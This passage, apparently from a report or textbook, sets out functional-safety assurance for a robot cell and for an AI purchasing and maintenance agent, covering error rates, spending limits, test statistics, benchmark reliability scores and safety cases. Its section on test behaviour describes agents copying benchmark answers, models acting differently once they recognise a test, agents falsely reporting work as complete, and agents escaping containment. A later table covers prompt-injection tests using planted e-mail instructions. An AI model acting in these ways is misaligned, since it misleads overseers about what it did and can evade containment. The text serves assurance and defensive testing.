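Now suppose System B makes a serious error in 0.1 per cent of its tasks, such as ordering the wrong part or closing a check that nobody did. A success rate of 99.9 per cent sounds good, but the agent does 50,000 tasks a year:

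0.001 × 50,000 = 50 serious errors

To match System A's yearly figure, System B could make only 0.0018 serious errors in 50,000 tasks, or about 3.6 per 100 million. Showing such a low rate through testing would require far more tasks than the plant gives the agent in a year.

The comparison is unfair to the agent because System A's figure counts failures of a safeguard, while System B's counts errors of the system doing the work. The arm might drop a box every day without changing the 0.0018. The arm's ordinary control program is a closer equivalent to the agent. Under IEC 61508, engineers cannot claim fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system unless they build it to the standard's requirements. For System A, that would be 0.06 dangerous failures a year, 33 times the figure for the stop function. Engineers achieve the lower figure by adding a separate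 safeguard, without having to make the whole robot that reliable.

System B's 50 errors also differ in severity. If each one were a wrong bearing that cost €40 to replace, the plant would lose €2,000 a year and might reasonably accept the loss. But one false entry for a light-curtain check could lead to an operator's death. The plant needs a separate target for each kind of harm, because a single error rate for the agent doesn't distinguish between them.

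### AI in and around safety functions: ISO/IEC TR 5469

Most of an agent's errors are systematic failures, since nothing in the model wears out. The usual protection against them is a disciplined development process, but developers train a model from data instead of writing it from a detailed specification. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, describes a resulting "gap" between how people build AI and what conventional safety standards recommend.

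ISO and IEC addressed this gap in January 2024 with a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report classifies AI by its role in safety and by how well engineers can assess it. It divides the role into six usage levels, shown here with examples from the plant.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
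|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | A camera model replaces the light curtain and decides when to stop the arm |
| A2 | Works in a safety-related system but cannot make its decisions | A model warns technicians that the curtain's signal is getting weaker |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A model writes the code that decides when to stop the arm |
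| B2 | Helps only in development, with no automated decisions in the function | A model helps an engineer design a diagnostic display |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A model chooses how to stack the boxes, which changes how often they jam and people reach in |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of separation and control | A model counts finished pallets on an isolated computer |

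There are also three technology classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. A simple formula whose values an engineer set by hand could qualify.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods, such as further testing, that achieve the necessary reduction in risk.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and engineers know of no additional methods that would make up the difference.

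One product can contain components from more than one class. The ordinary code that runs a neural network may be in Class I, while the trained network is in Class II or III.

At levels A1 to C, existing standards are sufficient for Class I, and Class II needs extra requirements. For Class III, ISO and IEC knew of no adequate methods when they published the document. At level D, designers can apply existing standards whatever the class of the AI. Level D is also the only level where the AI may continue learning during use.

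This is why designers often put a conventional safety function around an AI-controlled machine. If the AI cannot affect the stop function, engineers can assess the light curtain, controller and drives in the usual way, without having to explain how the model works.

System B's language model probably belongs in Class III. The agent was at level C at best when it could close light-curtain checks, because a false entry could leave a broken safety function in use. Removing that permission brings it closer to level D. But it still schedules other maintenance, and a missed brake inspection could let the arm travel too far after a stop signal. The agent could reach level D only if the plant put safety inspections on a separate calendar that the agent cannot change.

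Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, also want engineers to treat AI components as untrusted and check them from outside. They go further and call aligning opaque models intractable. Even if they are right, a better model is still worth having, because cutting System B's serious errors from 50 a year to 5 would leave far fewer for the safeguards to catch and would also reduce the errors that no safeguard covers.

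ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts. DIN's project notice, *Artificial intelligence*, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's proposal for Part 2, also titled *Artificial intelligence*, describes that part as guidance. Part 3 gives examples, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists it as a committee draft, which could still change, with a comment period that closed on 11 April 2026. Replacing a report that describes methods with a specification that sets requirements would give designers a firmer basis for their work, but it would not settle the specification's legal standing.

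### Limits on an AI-controlled robot

People often call external limits on AI "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a study on the subject, questions whether this view is over-simplistic and draws on safety engineering for more specific controls. Like a physical guardrail, a limit on AI works only if someone has decided where it goes and what it must stop.

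Suppose the plant gives System A a new AI model that plans the arm's movements from camera images, so that the arm can stack boxes of mixed sizes. The fence and light curtain can stay as they are. The integrator might also add a conventional program that limits the arm's speed and keeps the arm away from the fence. TR 5469 calls the permitted region a "safe envelope".

The limit has to allow for the distance the arm travels while stopping. An arm that slows steadily from 2 metres a second to a standstill in 0.3 seconds travels another 30 centimetres, so the program has to begin stopping it at least that far from the fence. The limit should not be so tight that the arm can only repeat the old stored movements, because the plant would then gain nothing from the new model.

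Limits are one of three designs in TR 5469. In the second, a monitor detects unsafe behaviour and switches to a simpler back-up controller or turns the power off. The third combines the outputs of several AI models, for example by a vote. As with the saw's contactors, this arrangement is weaker if a common cause can make several models fail together. Models with different training data and designs are less likely to make the same mistake, although even a large majority can be wrong.

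For a fenced robot, the simple conventional safeguard is hard to improve on because it works whatever is controlling the arm. If the plant removed the fence and had the arm recognise people by camera instead, the AI would become part of the safety function at level A1, and the plant would lose this advantage.

### Spending caps and other limits on System B

The same approach works for some of an agent's actions. Doshi and colleagues propose using separate software to intercept every tool call before it takes effect, so that safety does not depend on the model following its instructions. They sort rules into four groups, which could apply to System B as follows.

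| Rule | Example for System B |
|---|---|
| Block | Refuse any attempt to close a light-curtain check |
| Require | Open a new light-curtain test after every curtain repair |
| Allow | Reorder a listed part for up to €500 |
| Ask for confirmation | Have a human buyer approve orders above €500 |

The plant could add a cap of €5,000 per order, which the agent cannot exceed even with approval. The buyer would have to place any larger order personally. Ordinary code is enough to enforce this. Before each purchase, the program multiplies price by quantity, adds tax and delivery, and compares the total with the limits.

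Suppose a planner needs three filters at €60 each, or €180 in all, and the agent gets the quantity wrong. If it tries to buy 300, the total is €18,000 and the program blocks the order. If it tries to buy 30, the total is €1,800 and the order goes to the buyer. If it tries to buy six, the total is €360 and the order goes through. The plant then has three filters too many and has spent an extra €180.

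The cap limits how much one mistake can cost, but it does not make the agent more accurate, just as a fence does not improve the arm's aim. A cap on each order also does not limit the number of orders. If all of System B's 137 daily tasks were purchases of €5,000, the plant could spend €685,000 in a day. The program therefore needs a running total too. The draft domain's limit of €5,000 a week would stop a long series of small orders, whether they came from an error or from a planner splitting up a large purchase.

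If the program takes the price from the agent's own summary, an agent that misreads €4,800 as €480 will pass the check. The program should get the price directly from the supplier's system, much as the light curtain uses its own sensors and does not rely on the arm's program. The bank could also enforce a limit on the agent's payment card. A fault in the integrator's software would be unlikely to affect the bank's, so the two limits would have few common causes of failure.

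Restricted accounts limit what the agent can read or change. System B could have a database account that can change maintenance dates but cannot open payroll files or close safety checks. This is usually better than an instruction in the prompt, because the database will block a forbidden action even if the model misinterprets or fails to follow the rule. HSE advises preferring simple technical solutions to complex ones in industrial protective systems, and that advice applies well here.

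Reversible actions give people time to correct a mistake. The plant could choose suppliers that allow free cancellation for 24 hours, and the database could keep the old version of every record. But somebody has to notice the mistake in time. If a technician discovers the wrong bearing only when fitting it three weeks later, it is too late to cancel the order for free.

An agent also needs a safe way to stop. If the spending program loses its connection to the budget records, it should refuse new orders. Unlike a robot arm, an agent can do harm by stopping halfway through a job. For example, it may have cancelled an order for a conveyor bearing without placing the replacement order, leaving the conveyor without a bearing. The integrator could pass unfinished tasks to the buyer and keep a simple back-up program that reorders common parts whenever stock falls below a fixed level.

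### Harm that a number cannot limit

A spending program can check a €1,800 purchase against a €500 limit, but no similar check shows whether a message is dangerous. A false message that the robot cell has no power reads exactly like a true one, and a false maintenance record may have the right format, a plausible date and a real technician's name.

Sometimes the integrator can turn the problem into one that ordinary code can check. The rule for the light-curtain test does this by requiring a recorded stop from the cell's controller. Before the message about power is sent, software could compare the claim with the position of the main switch. These checks work because the plant has an independent source for each fact. It has no such source for most of what an agent might write to a supplier or a technician.

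Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that, for general-purpose agents that do office work, it is hard to specify a correct result, let alone check for one. They accept that the checker may have to use AI, provided that it differs from the system it checks. Doshi and colleagues are more sceptical, because checks by a model can catch some problems but provide no guarantees.

A second model is less useful as a reviewer if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose it reviews System B's work and misses one serious error in ten. If its mistakes are independent of the agent's, the 50 errors a year fall to 5. But suppose 20 of the 50 come from ambiguous notes that mislead both models. The reviewer then misses all 20 and another 3 of the remaining 30, leaving 23. The reviewer would still help, but the plant should not count on a tenfold improvement.

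### The limits of human approval

Asking a person to approve each action may help because people can understand a message in context, but it works much less well when there are too many requests. Doshi and colleagues note that excessive notifications lead to habituation, in which people stop paying attention.

Someone who had to approve all of System B's tasks would get about 137 requests a day, which would take more than two hours at one minute each. Only one request in a thousand, or roughly one a week, would contain a serious error. After several hundred correct requests in a row, many people would start to click "approve" without reading.

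The plant should require the buyer's approval only for a small number of decisions that matter. If only orders between €500 and €5,000 needed approval, there might be three a day, and the buyer could spend ten minutes on each. The buyer also needs information that does not come from the agent. A request to "approve bearing for conveyor, €640" gives the buyer almost no way to find a mistake, but if the manufacturer's parts list is shown beside it, the buyer can compare the part numbers.

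TR 5469 includes a similar idea, in which a separate system shows the supervisor the likely results of a decision. TR 5469 also cautions that human supervision may not reduce risk enough and can even add to it. For example, a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road may take over because they cannot understand why the automated car is going so slowly.

Human approval would probably not have prevented the false entry for the light-curtain test either. A supervisor asked to approve it would have read "Curtain repair finished" in the technician's note and quite possibly made the same mistake as the agent. To catch the error, the supervisor would have needed to go to the cell and break the beams with a test rod.

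## Testing and what the results can prove

If the arm stops when a technician breaks the light curtain's beams with a test rod, the test shows that the curtain works at that moment. System A's designer has to support a much stronger claim, that the stop function will fail dangerously no more than 3 times in 10 million hours. Testing could support this claim in principle, but a lower permitted failure rate requires more testing.

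### The limit after a clean test

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of its tasks, and an error in one task does not affect the next. The chance that it completes one task without a serious error is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it completes *n* tasks in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that makes a serious error once in 1,000 tasks would complete 100 tasks without one about 90 per cent of the time. A test of 100 tasks with no serious errors is therefore weak evidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

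Statisticians turn this around and ask which error rates would make a clean result surprising. By convention, surprising usually means a chance of less than 5 per cent. The limit is the value of *p* at which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials would be less than one in twenty. For a machine that runs continuously, *n* is the number of hours of operation instead of the number of trials.

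| Claim | Failure-free testing needed | Time for one system |
|---|---|---|
| System A: at most 3 dangerous failures in 10 million hours | 10 million hours | 1,141 years, day and night |
| System B: at most 50 serious errors a year | 3,000 tasks | 22 days |
| System B: at most 5 serious errors a year | 30,000 tasks | 7 months |
| System B: at most 0.0018 serious errors a year, the same as System A's stop function | 83 million tasks | 1,667 years |

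If System B completes 3,000 tasks in three weeks without a serious error, that result is still compatible with 50 serious errors a year. A single error in those tasks would raise the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 79 errors a year. A fairly good agent can also fail the test by bad luck. At a true rate of 10 errors a year, it has a 45 per cent chance of making at least one error in 3,000 tasks.

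Repeating a test until the agent passes can make the pass weaker evidence. Suppose the integrator makes a small change after each failure, retests, and shows the plant only the pass. If the changes make no difference and the agent still errs once in 1,000 tasks, it has a 5 per cent chance of passing each test and a 64 per cent chance of passing at least one of 20. The plant should therefore ask to see the results of every attempt.

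An integrator can run many copies of an agent at once, which is harder to do with a robot cell. If a task takes five minutes, 1,000 copies would finish 83 million tasks in about 290 days. Marking the tasks is harder than running them, because one person spending a minute on each would need roughly 800 years of full-time work to decide which contained a serious error. A program could mark them faster, but a clean result would prove very little unless the program caught practically every serious error.

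Software engineers ran into this limit long before AI agents existed. In the early 1990s, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, showed that classical statistical methods would require impractical amounts of testing for life-critical software. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, could not avoid the problem. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". He and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument in 1993 about systems that need extremely high dependability.

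Ashmore (2014), however, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although probably not in every case. Where they can, only following a standard may mean missing opportunities to reduce risk. This position is easier to reconcile with Butler and Finelli's than the papers' titles suggest, because Butler and Finelli were concerned with life-critical software, which has extremely low failure targets. A plant that can tolerate five wrong bearings a year needs 30,000 error-free tasks, which is a lot but not unreasonable.

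### Why System A can still win approval

Engineers divide the safety claim for a robot cell into parts that they can check separately, because they cannot run the cell for 1,141 years before using it in production.

The logic in System A's safety controller is simple enough to test completely. Suppose the controller has four two-state inputs: whether the beams are clear or broken, whether the cell is in automatic or manual mode, whether someone is pressing the reset button, and whether the contactors have opened correctly. A technician could test all 16 combinations and measure the stopping time in a morning.

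The components have known failure rates. To show that a contactor fails dangerously no more than twice in a million hours, a manufacturer needs 1.5 million failure-free hours, which it can get by running 1,000 contactors for about nine weeks. The designer then combines the components' rates, as Lundteigen does for the saw. System A's figure of 3 in 10 million hours comes from such a calculation.

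Engineers can also create faults on purpose, a method called fault injection. They might cut the curtain's cable, or hold one contactor closed as if its contacts had welded together, and confirm that the arm still stops. A contactor can fail in only a few ways, so the list of faults to try is short.

Finally, because the design stays the same, last year's results still apply, and so does experience with other cells of the same design. Regular checks also limit how long a hidden fault can last. If a technician checks the curtain with the test rod every Monday, a forgotten bypass wire will stay in place for a week at most.

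### What an agent lacks

System B can receive far more than 16 combinations of inputs. Much of its input is text, and even a 20-word e-mail drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 common words could take 10⁶⁰ forms, most of them nonsense. No integrator can test them all, and an engineer cannot read the model's logic to find out which ones matter.

The integrator also cannot calculate the agent's failure rate from the failure rates of its components. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives an example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong even though no single component appears to have failed.

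They also cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. Multiplying the separate failure rates would therefore make a pair of such agents look much safer than it is, as with the saw's two contactors.

Fault injection partly works. The integrator can make a supplier's website time out or have the database return a garbled record, then check how the agent reacts. But there is no list of the ways the model's own reasoning could go wrong.

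The design is also less stable. According to Pan and colleagues, evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested, so a change to the model, prompt or tools means retesting whatever it affects. If the developer replaced the model every three months, System B would do 12,500 tasks between replacements. Even if none of them produced a serious error, the plant could claim only that the rate of serious errors was below 3 in 12,500, or 12 a year, before it had to start counting again.

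The safeguards around the agent are easier to test than the agent itself, because ordinary software enforces the spending limits. An engineer can try orders of €499.99, €500 and €500.01, disconnect the budget records, and check that the program responds correctly each time. This is another reason to rely on those safeguards for safety as much as possible.

### Test tasks and real tasks

The 3/*n* limit applies to real work only if the test tasks resemble a random sample of that work. Suppose one real task in 500 involves two parts with almost identical numbers, and the agent picks the wrong one half the time. At 50,000 tasks a year, that makes 100 such tasks and 50 errors. If the integrator writes the test from a list of common parts, it will include none of these cases. The agent could pass a million tests and still make 50 errors a year.

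Repeating the same tasks can provide much less evidence than running the same number of different tasks. If an integrator runs 300 tasks ten times each, and the agent nearly always gets the same result on the same task, the 3,000 results are closer to 300 independent trials. The estimated upper limit is then 500 serious errors a year instead of 50.

The plant must also decide what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, and they count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the matter to a person. But under many simple tests, an agent that guesses between two bearings and happens to choose correctly would pass, and an agent that asks the buyer which one is right would fail because it didn't complete the order. Pan and colleagues' definition makes more sense for System B, since a lucky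 guess is no evidence that the next order will be right.

The plant's own records are probably the best source of test tasks. The integrator can draw a random sample of last year's requests and run them against a copy of the maintenance database. But if the agent e-mails a supplier during the test and nobody sent that e-mail last year, the records won't contain a reply. Someone has to invent one, and the realism of the test then depends on how well that person can guess what the supplier would have written.

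### Errors over many steps

An agent's task can take many steps, and the agent can make a mistake at any of them. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that 50 steps all succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.5% | 98% |

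System B's order for a conveyor bearing took about five tool calls, so it is in the most favourable column. If a planner asked the agent to arrange a week's maintenance shutdown, the task might easily take 50 calls. For 99.9 per cent of such tasks to succeed, no more than about one call in 50,000 could fail.

Real agents can do better than the table suggests. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, a 99 per cent success rate per step effectively becomes 99.9 per cent, and 95 per cent of the 50-step tasks succeed. Mistakes may also cluster in a few difficult tasks, which leaves more of the others free of errors. But while an agent can correct a wrong part number in a draft, a mistaken message to a technician may have done harm before anyone notices.

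### The 2026 study of agent reliability

A test that reports only a single success rate leaves out much of what a plant needs to know, including whether the agent fails on the same tasks every time. If an agent fails on a tenth of its tasks, the plant can give those tasks to a person only if they are the same ones each time.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore measured twelve aspects of reliability alongside accuracy. They took the general approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers also ask how consistently a system behaves and how bad its failures are. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026:

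- **OpenAI:** GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, two versions of GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5
- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- **Anthropic:** Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

The researchers tested the models on two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent serves a simulated customer and can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. The airline tasks are more like System B's work than the GAIA questions are, since the agent changes records and handles money.

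Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, simulated faults in the tools, and changed the format of dates and other data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used a separate model, GPT-4o, to find rule violations in the records and judge how serious they were.

The measures explained in the table all run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The ranges come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the same researchers publish their scores, and are averages over both benchmarks.

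| Group | Measure | Calculation | Range over the 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2 × success rate − 1)² for each task, then the average | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Types of action | Similarity in the mix of actions from run to run | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Similarity in the sequence of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Stability of cost, time and similar quantities | 0.68–0.81 |
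| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool faults divided by normal accuracy, up to 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Formats | The same ratio with changed data formats | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Wording | The same ratio with reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success had a higher confidence rating than a failure | 0.54–0.75 |
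| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rules | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, in tasks that had one | 0.39–0.88 |

Outcome consistency measures how reliably an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If an agent succeeds in four of five attempts, or 80 per cent, its score for that task is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.6² = 0.36. Five successes score 1, and three score only 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the result is the same every time. An old model can therefore look consistent even if it usually fails. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 20.5 per cent and an outcome consistency of 0.76.

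In an early version of the paper, a mistake in this formula gave a score of zero to every task on which the five results were not identical. The researchers corrected it after four readers independently pointed it out, so the final scores are not comparable with those that circulated in early 2026.

### Reliability rose less than accuracy

The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately so that a good average cannot hide a rare but serious violation. These are the results for five of the models, again averaged over both benchmarks.

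| Model | Accuracy | Reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

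Reliability improved less than accuracy between Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Measured by distance from a perfect score, which is the fairer comparison, the share of tasks failed fell by about three quarters, from 83 to 20 per cent, while the shortfall in reliability fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15. The raw scores exaggerate the difference, since accuracy rose almost fivefold while reliability went from 0.69 to 0.85. A weak model gets credit for failing consistently, so its reliability score has less room to improve.

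Progress has been greater on the airline tasks than on GAIA. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 60.3 per cent and a reliability of 0.81. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 79.5 per cent and 0.89 for the newer model.

**Consistency** improved least. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from one run to the next but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 for consistency on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks' tighter structure may explain the difference. If so, limiting System B to a few tools and a short parts list should make it more repeatable as well as safer.

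**Robustness** was high except to changes in wording. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google gives Gemini 2.5 Flash a wording score of 0.69 on GAIA, which means rewording the questions would cut its success rate from about 47 to 32 per cent. A planner at the plant might ask for "a new bearing for line 2" one week and "a replacement for the worn bearing on the second conveyor" the next, so the integrator should test both wordings.

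Twelve of the 15 models scored at least 0.95 on tool faults, but this is limited evidence because the test was not severe. The test program introduced a fault into 20 per cent of calls, then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 per cent chance of success on successive attempts. Only about one fault in ten survives all three retries, so the agent would meet a lasting error in roughly 2 per cent of its calls.

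**Predictability** matters for any plan to involve a person only when the agent is unsure. Newer models are better at estimating how often they succeed, but they are still poor at predicting which tasks will go wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.80 on calibration but only 0.54 on discrimination, where random guessing would score 0.50. If System B used that model and sent only its low-confidence orders to the buyer, the buyer would catch few more mistakes than by checking the same number of orders at random. Fixed rules, such as the €500 limit, are a better way to choose which orders the buyer checks.

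Safety violations became rarer in newer models, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 broke a rule about 6 per cent of the time. The same rate at System B's volume would mean about 3,200 violations a year before any safeguards, although System B buys spare parts rather than running an airline help desk, so its rate could differ. A language model judged what counted as a violation, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this method has reliability problems of its own.

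These benchmarks are far too small to establish a low failure rate. The 26 airline tasks, run five times each, give 130 results. Even a model with a perfect score could have an error rate of up to 3 in 130, or more than 1,100 errors a year for System B. The true limit is higher because the repeated runs are not independent. The study is much more useful for comparing models and showing an integrator what to measure.

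The tracker covers only these 15 models. The researchers had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models may well score higher. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one harness for each benchmark, and a better harness might have made the same models more reliable.

### Models that behave differently under test

Agents can sometimes pass a test without doing the work. While preparing the final version of their study, the Princeton researchers found three ways an agent could find GAIA's answers. The answer to each question was in a file the agent could access, the names of some folders revealed which benchmark it was, and copies of the answers were online. In many runs, the agent went straight to one of those copies. The researchers closed all three routes, but an integrator who builds a private test for System B could easily leave a similar one open.

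A harder problem arises if the model behaves differently because it has recognised a test. A light curtain reacts the same way whether an inspector or an operator breaks the beams. Someone can design a machine to respond differently during a test, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that detected emissions tests. A language model can do this without anyone intending it, since it may recognise a test from clues such as an invented company name or an unusually neat database. If it is more careful as a result, even 83 million test tasks without a failure would put an upper limit only on its failure rate in tests.

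The folder names that revealed the GAIA benchmark were a clue of this kind. Such clues make a model's test results harder to rely on, but they do not show that the results are wrong, because a model can recognise a test without behaving better during it.

An agent might also do worse work than it reports, and a simple test of System B could easily miss this. Suppose the manufacturer's parts list is missing, and the agent picks a bearing from an old order and reports that the job is complete. If the bearing happens to fit, a test that checks only the final order will count this as a success. The integrator should compare the agent's report with the harness's record of every tool call, which would show that the agent never opened the parts list.

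Testing an agent on real work removes many of the clues that it is being tested. But giving an unproven agent real permissions can be dangerous. Pan and colleagues mention cybersecurity evaluations in which agents escaped containment and affected real systems. The plant could instead run System B alongside its human buyer for a few months. The agent would receive the planners' actual requests and draft orders, while the buyer placed the real orders without seeing the drafts. The plant could then examine every difference between the drafts and the real orders. The e-mails are again the weak point, because a supplier cannot answer a question that the agent drafted but never sent.

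## Writing the safety case

System A's integrator now has a hazard analysis, a failure-rate calculation and a set of test results, but none of these alone shows that the cell is safe enough to use. A safety case is the written argument that connects them. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a British defence standard that requires the argument to show, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting.

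The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. In each industry, regulators moved from prescribing designs to setting goals, and companies had to show how they met those goals.

### The parts of a case

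A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a fact that supports it, such as a measurement, and the argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough. The case also needs to include its assumptions, the conditions under which the argument holds.

One claim in System A's safety case is that a hand passing through the light curtain cannot reach the moving arm. The evidence is a measurement that the arm stops 0.3 seconds after something breaks a beam. The argument is that a hand moving at 2 metres a second covers 60 centimetres in that time, and the curtain is 80 centimetres from the nearest point the arm can reach. One assumption is that the brake stays in good condition. If wear adds 0.1 seconds, the hand covers the full 80 centimetres, leaving no safety margin.

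The technical file of an ordinary machine contains much of the same evidence as a safety case, such as drawings, the risk assessment and test reports. It needs less argument because the people who wrote the standards have already done much of the arguing. If the standard's questions lead to PL d for System A, the integrator has to show that the stop function meets PL d but does not have to defend PL d as a sensible target.

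*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes three ways to justify a system: showing that it complies with rules, that it behaves as required, or that its known vulnerabilities are under control. A technical file relies mainly on the first. System B's integrator has no equally detailed standard to follow, so must rely much more on the other two.

### A short case for System A

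The main claim is that the cell is acceptably safe for stacking sealed cartons of up to 15 kilograms, with operators outside the fence and only trained technicians inside. Three narrower claims support it:

- People outside the fence can reach the arm only through the opening. The evidence is the fence drawings and an inspection on site.
- The arm stops before a hand coming through the opening can reach it. The evidence is the measured stopping time, the test of all 16 input combinations, and the calculated rate of 3 dangerous failures in 10 million hours.
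- Nobody is inside while the arm can move at full speed. The evidence is the lockout procedure for repairs, the speed limit for programming, and the technicians' training records.

Anyone within the arm's reach is either inside the fence or reaching through it, so the three claims cover everyone it could strike. The case assumes that someone tests the curtain every week, replaces worn parts and reviews the case after any change to the cell.

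The third claim is the weakest because it depends on people following a procedure when they are in a hurry, and most of the deaths in Layne's records happened during maintenance.

### A short case for System B

Readers of an agent's safety case need to know what would have to fail for each claim to be false. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates claims based on outside controls from claims based on the model's own behaviour. For example, a claim that an agent won't carry out dangerous requests depends on an outside control if a filter blocks them, and on the model's behaviour if the model refuses because of its training.

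System B's main claim could be that the agent is acceptably safe for reordering listed parts and scheduling maintenance at this plant when it uses the model, instructions and tools that the integrator tested. The supporting claims might look like this, though the test results here are invented.

| Claim | Basis | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent spends no more than €5,000 a week | Limits in code | Orders just below, at and above each limit; a separate limit on the payment card | A wrong part can cost more than its price if it stops the conveyor |
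| The agent cannot close a light-curtain check | Limits in code | The database refused every attempt | Someone may later widen the agent's permissions |
| The agent makes at most 50 serious errors a year | Test results | No serious errors in 3,000 tasks sampled from last year's requests | Next year's requests may be different |
| The agent does not follow instructions in suppliers' e-mails | Test results and trust in the model | The agent followed none of 200 planted instructions | An attacker may use wording that nobody tested |
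| The agent never tells a technician that a live robot cell has no power | Trust in the model | No such message appeared in testing | **Weakest link:** one false message could kill someone |

More testing would add little support for the last claim. If the agent could message technicians only through fixed templates that don't mention power, the claim would depend on the code that enforces the templates rather than on test results. Technicians should still lock off the power themselves whatever a message says, so System B's safety case also depends on the third claim in System A's.

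### Trying to defeat the argument

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in assurance, and developed the Assurance 2.0 method partly to counter them.

The method allows only five kinds of step in an argument. System A's case can illustrate all of them:

- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise, for example by replacing "the curtain is reliable" with a maximum failure rate.
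- **Decomposition** divides a claim into parts, such as one for each component.
- **Calculation** combines the components' failure rates.
- **Substitution** replaces one claim with another that supports it, such as moving from "the arm stopped in tests" to "the arm stops in use".
- **Evidence incorporation** attaches a test report or other record.

Each step should normally be deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt any part of the case.

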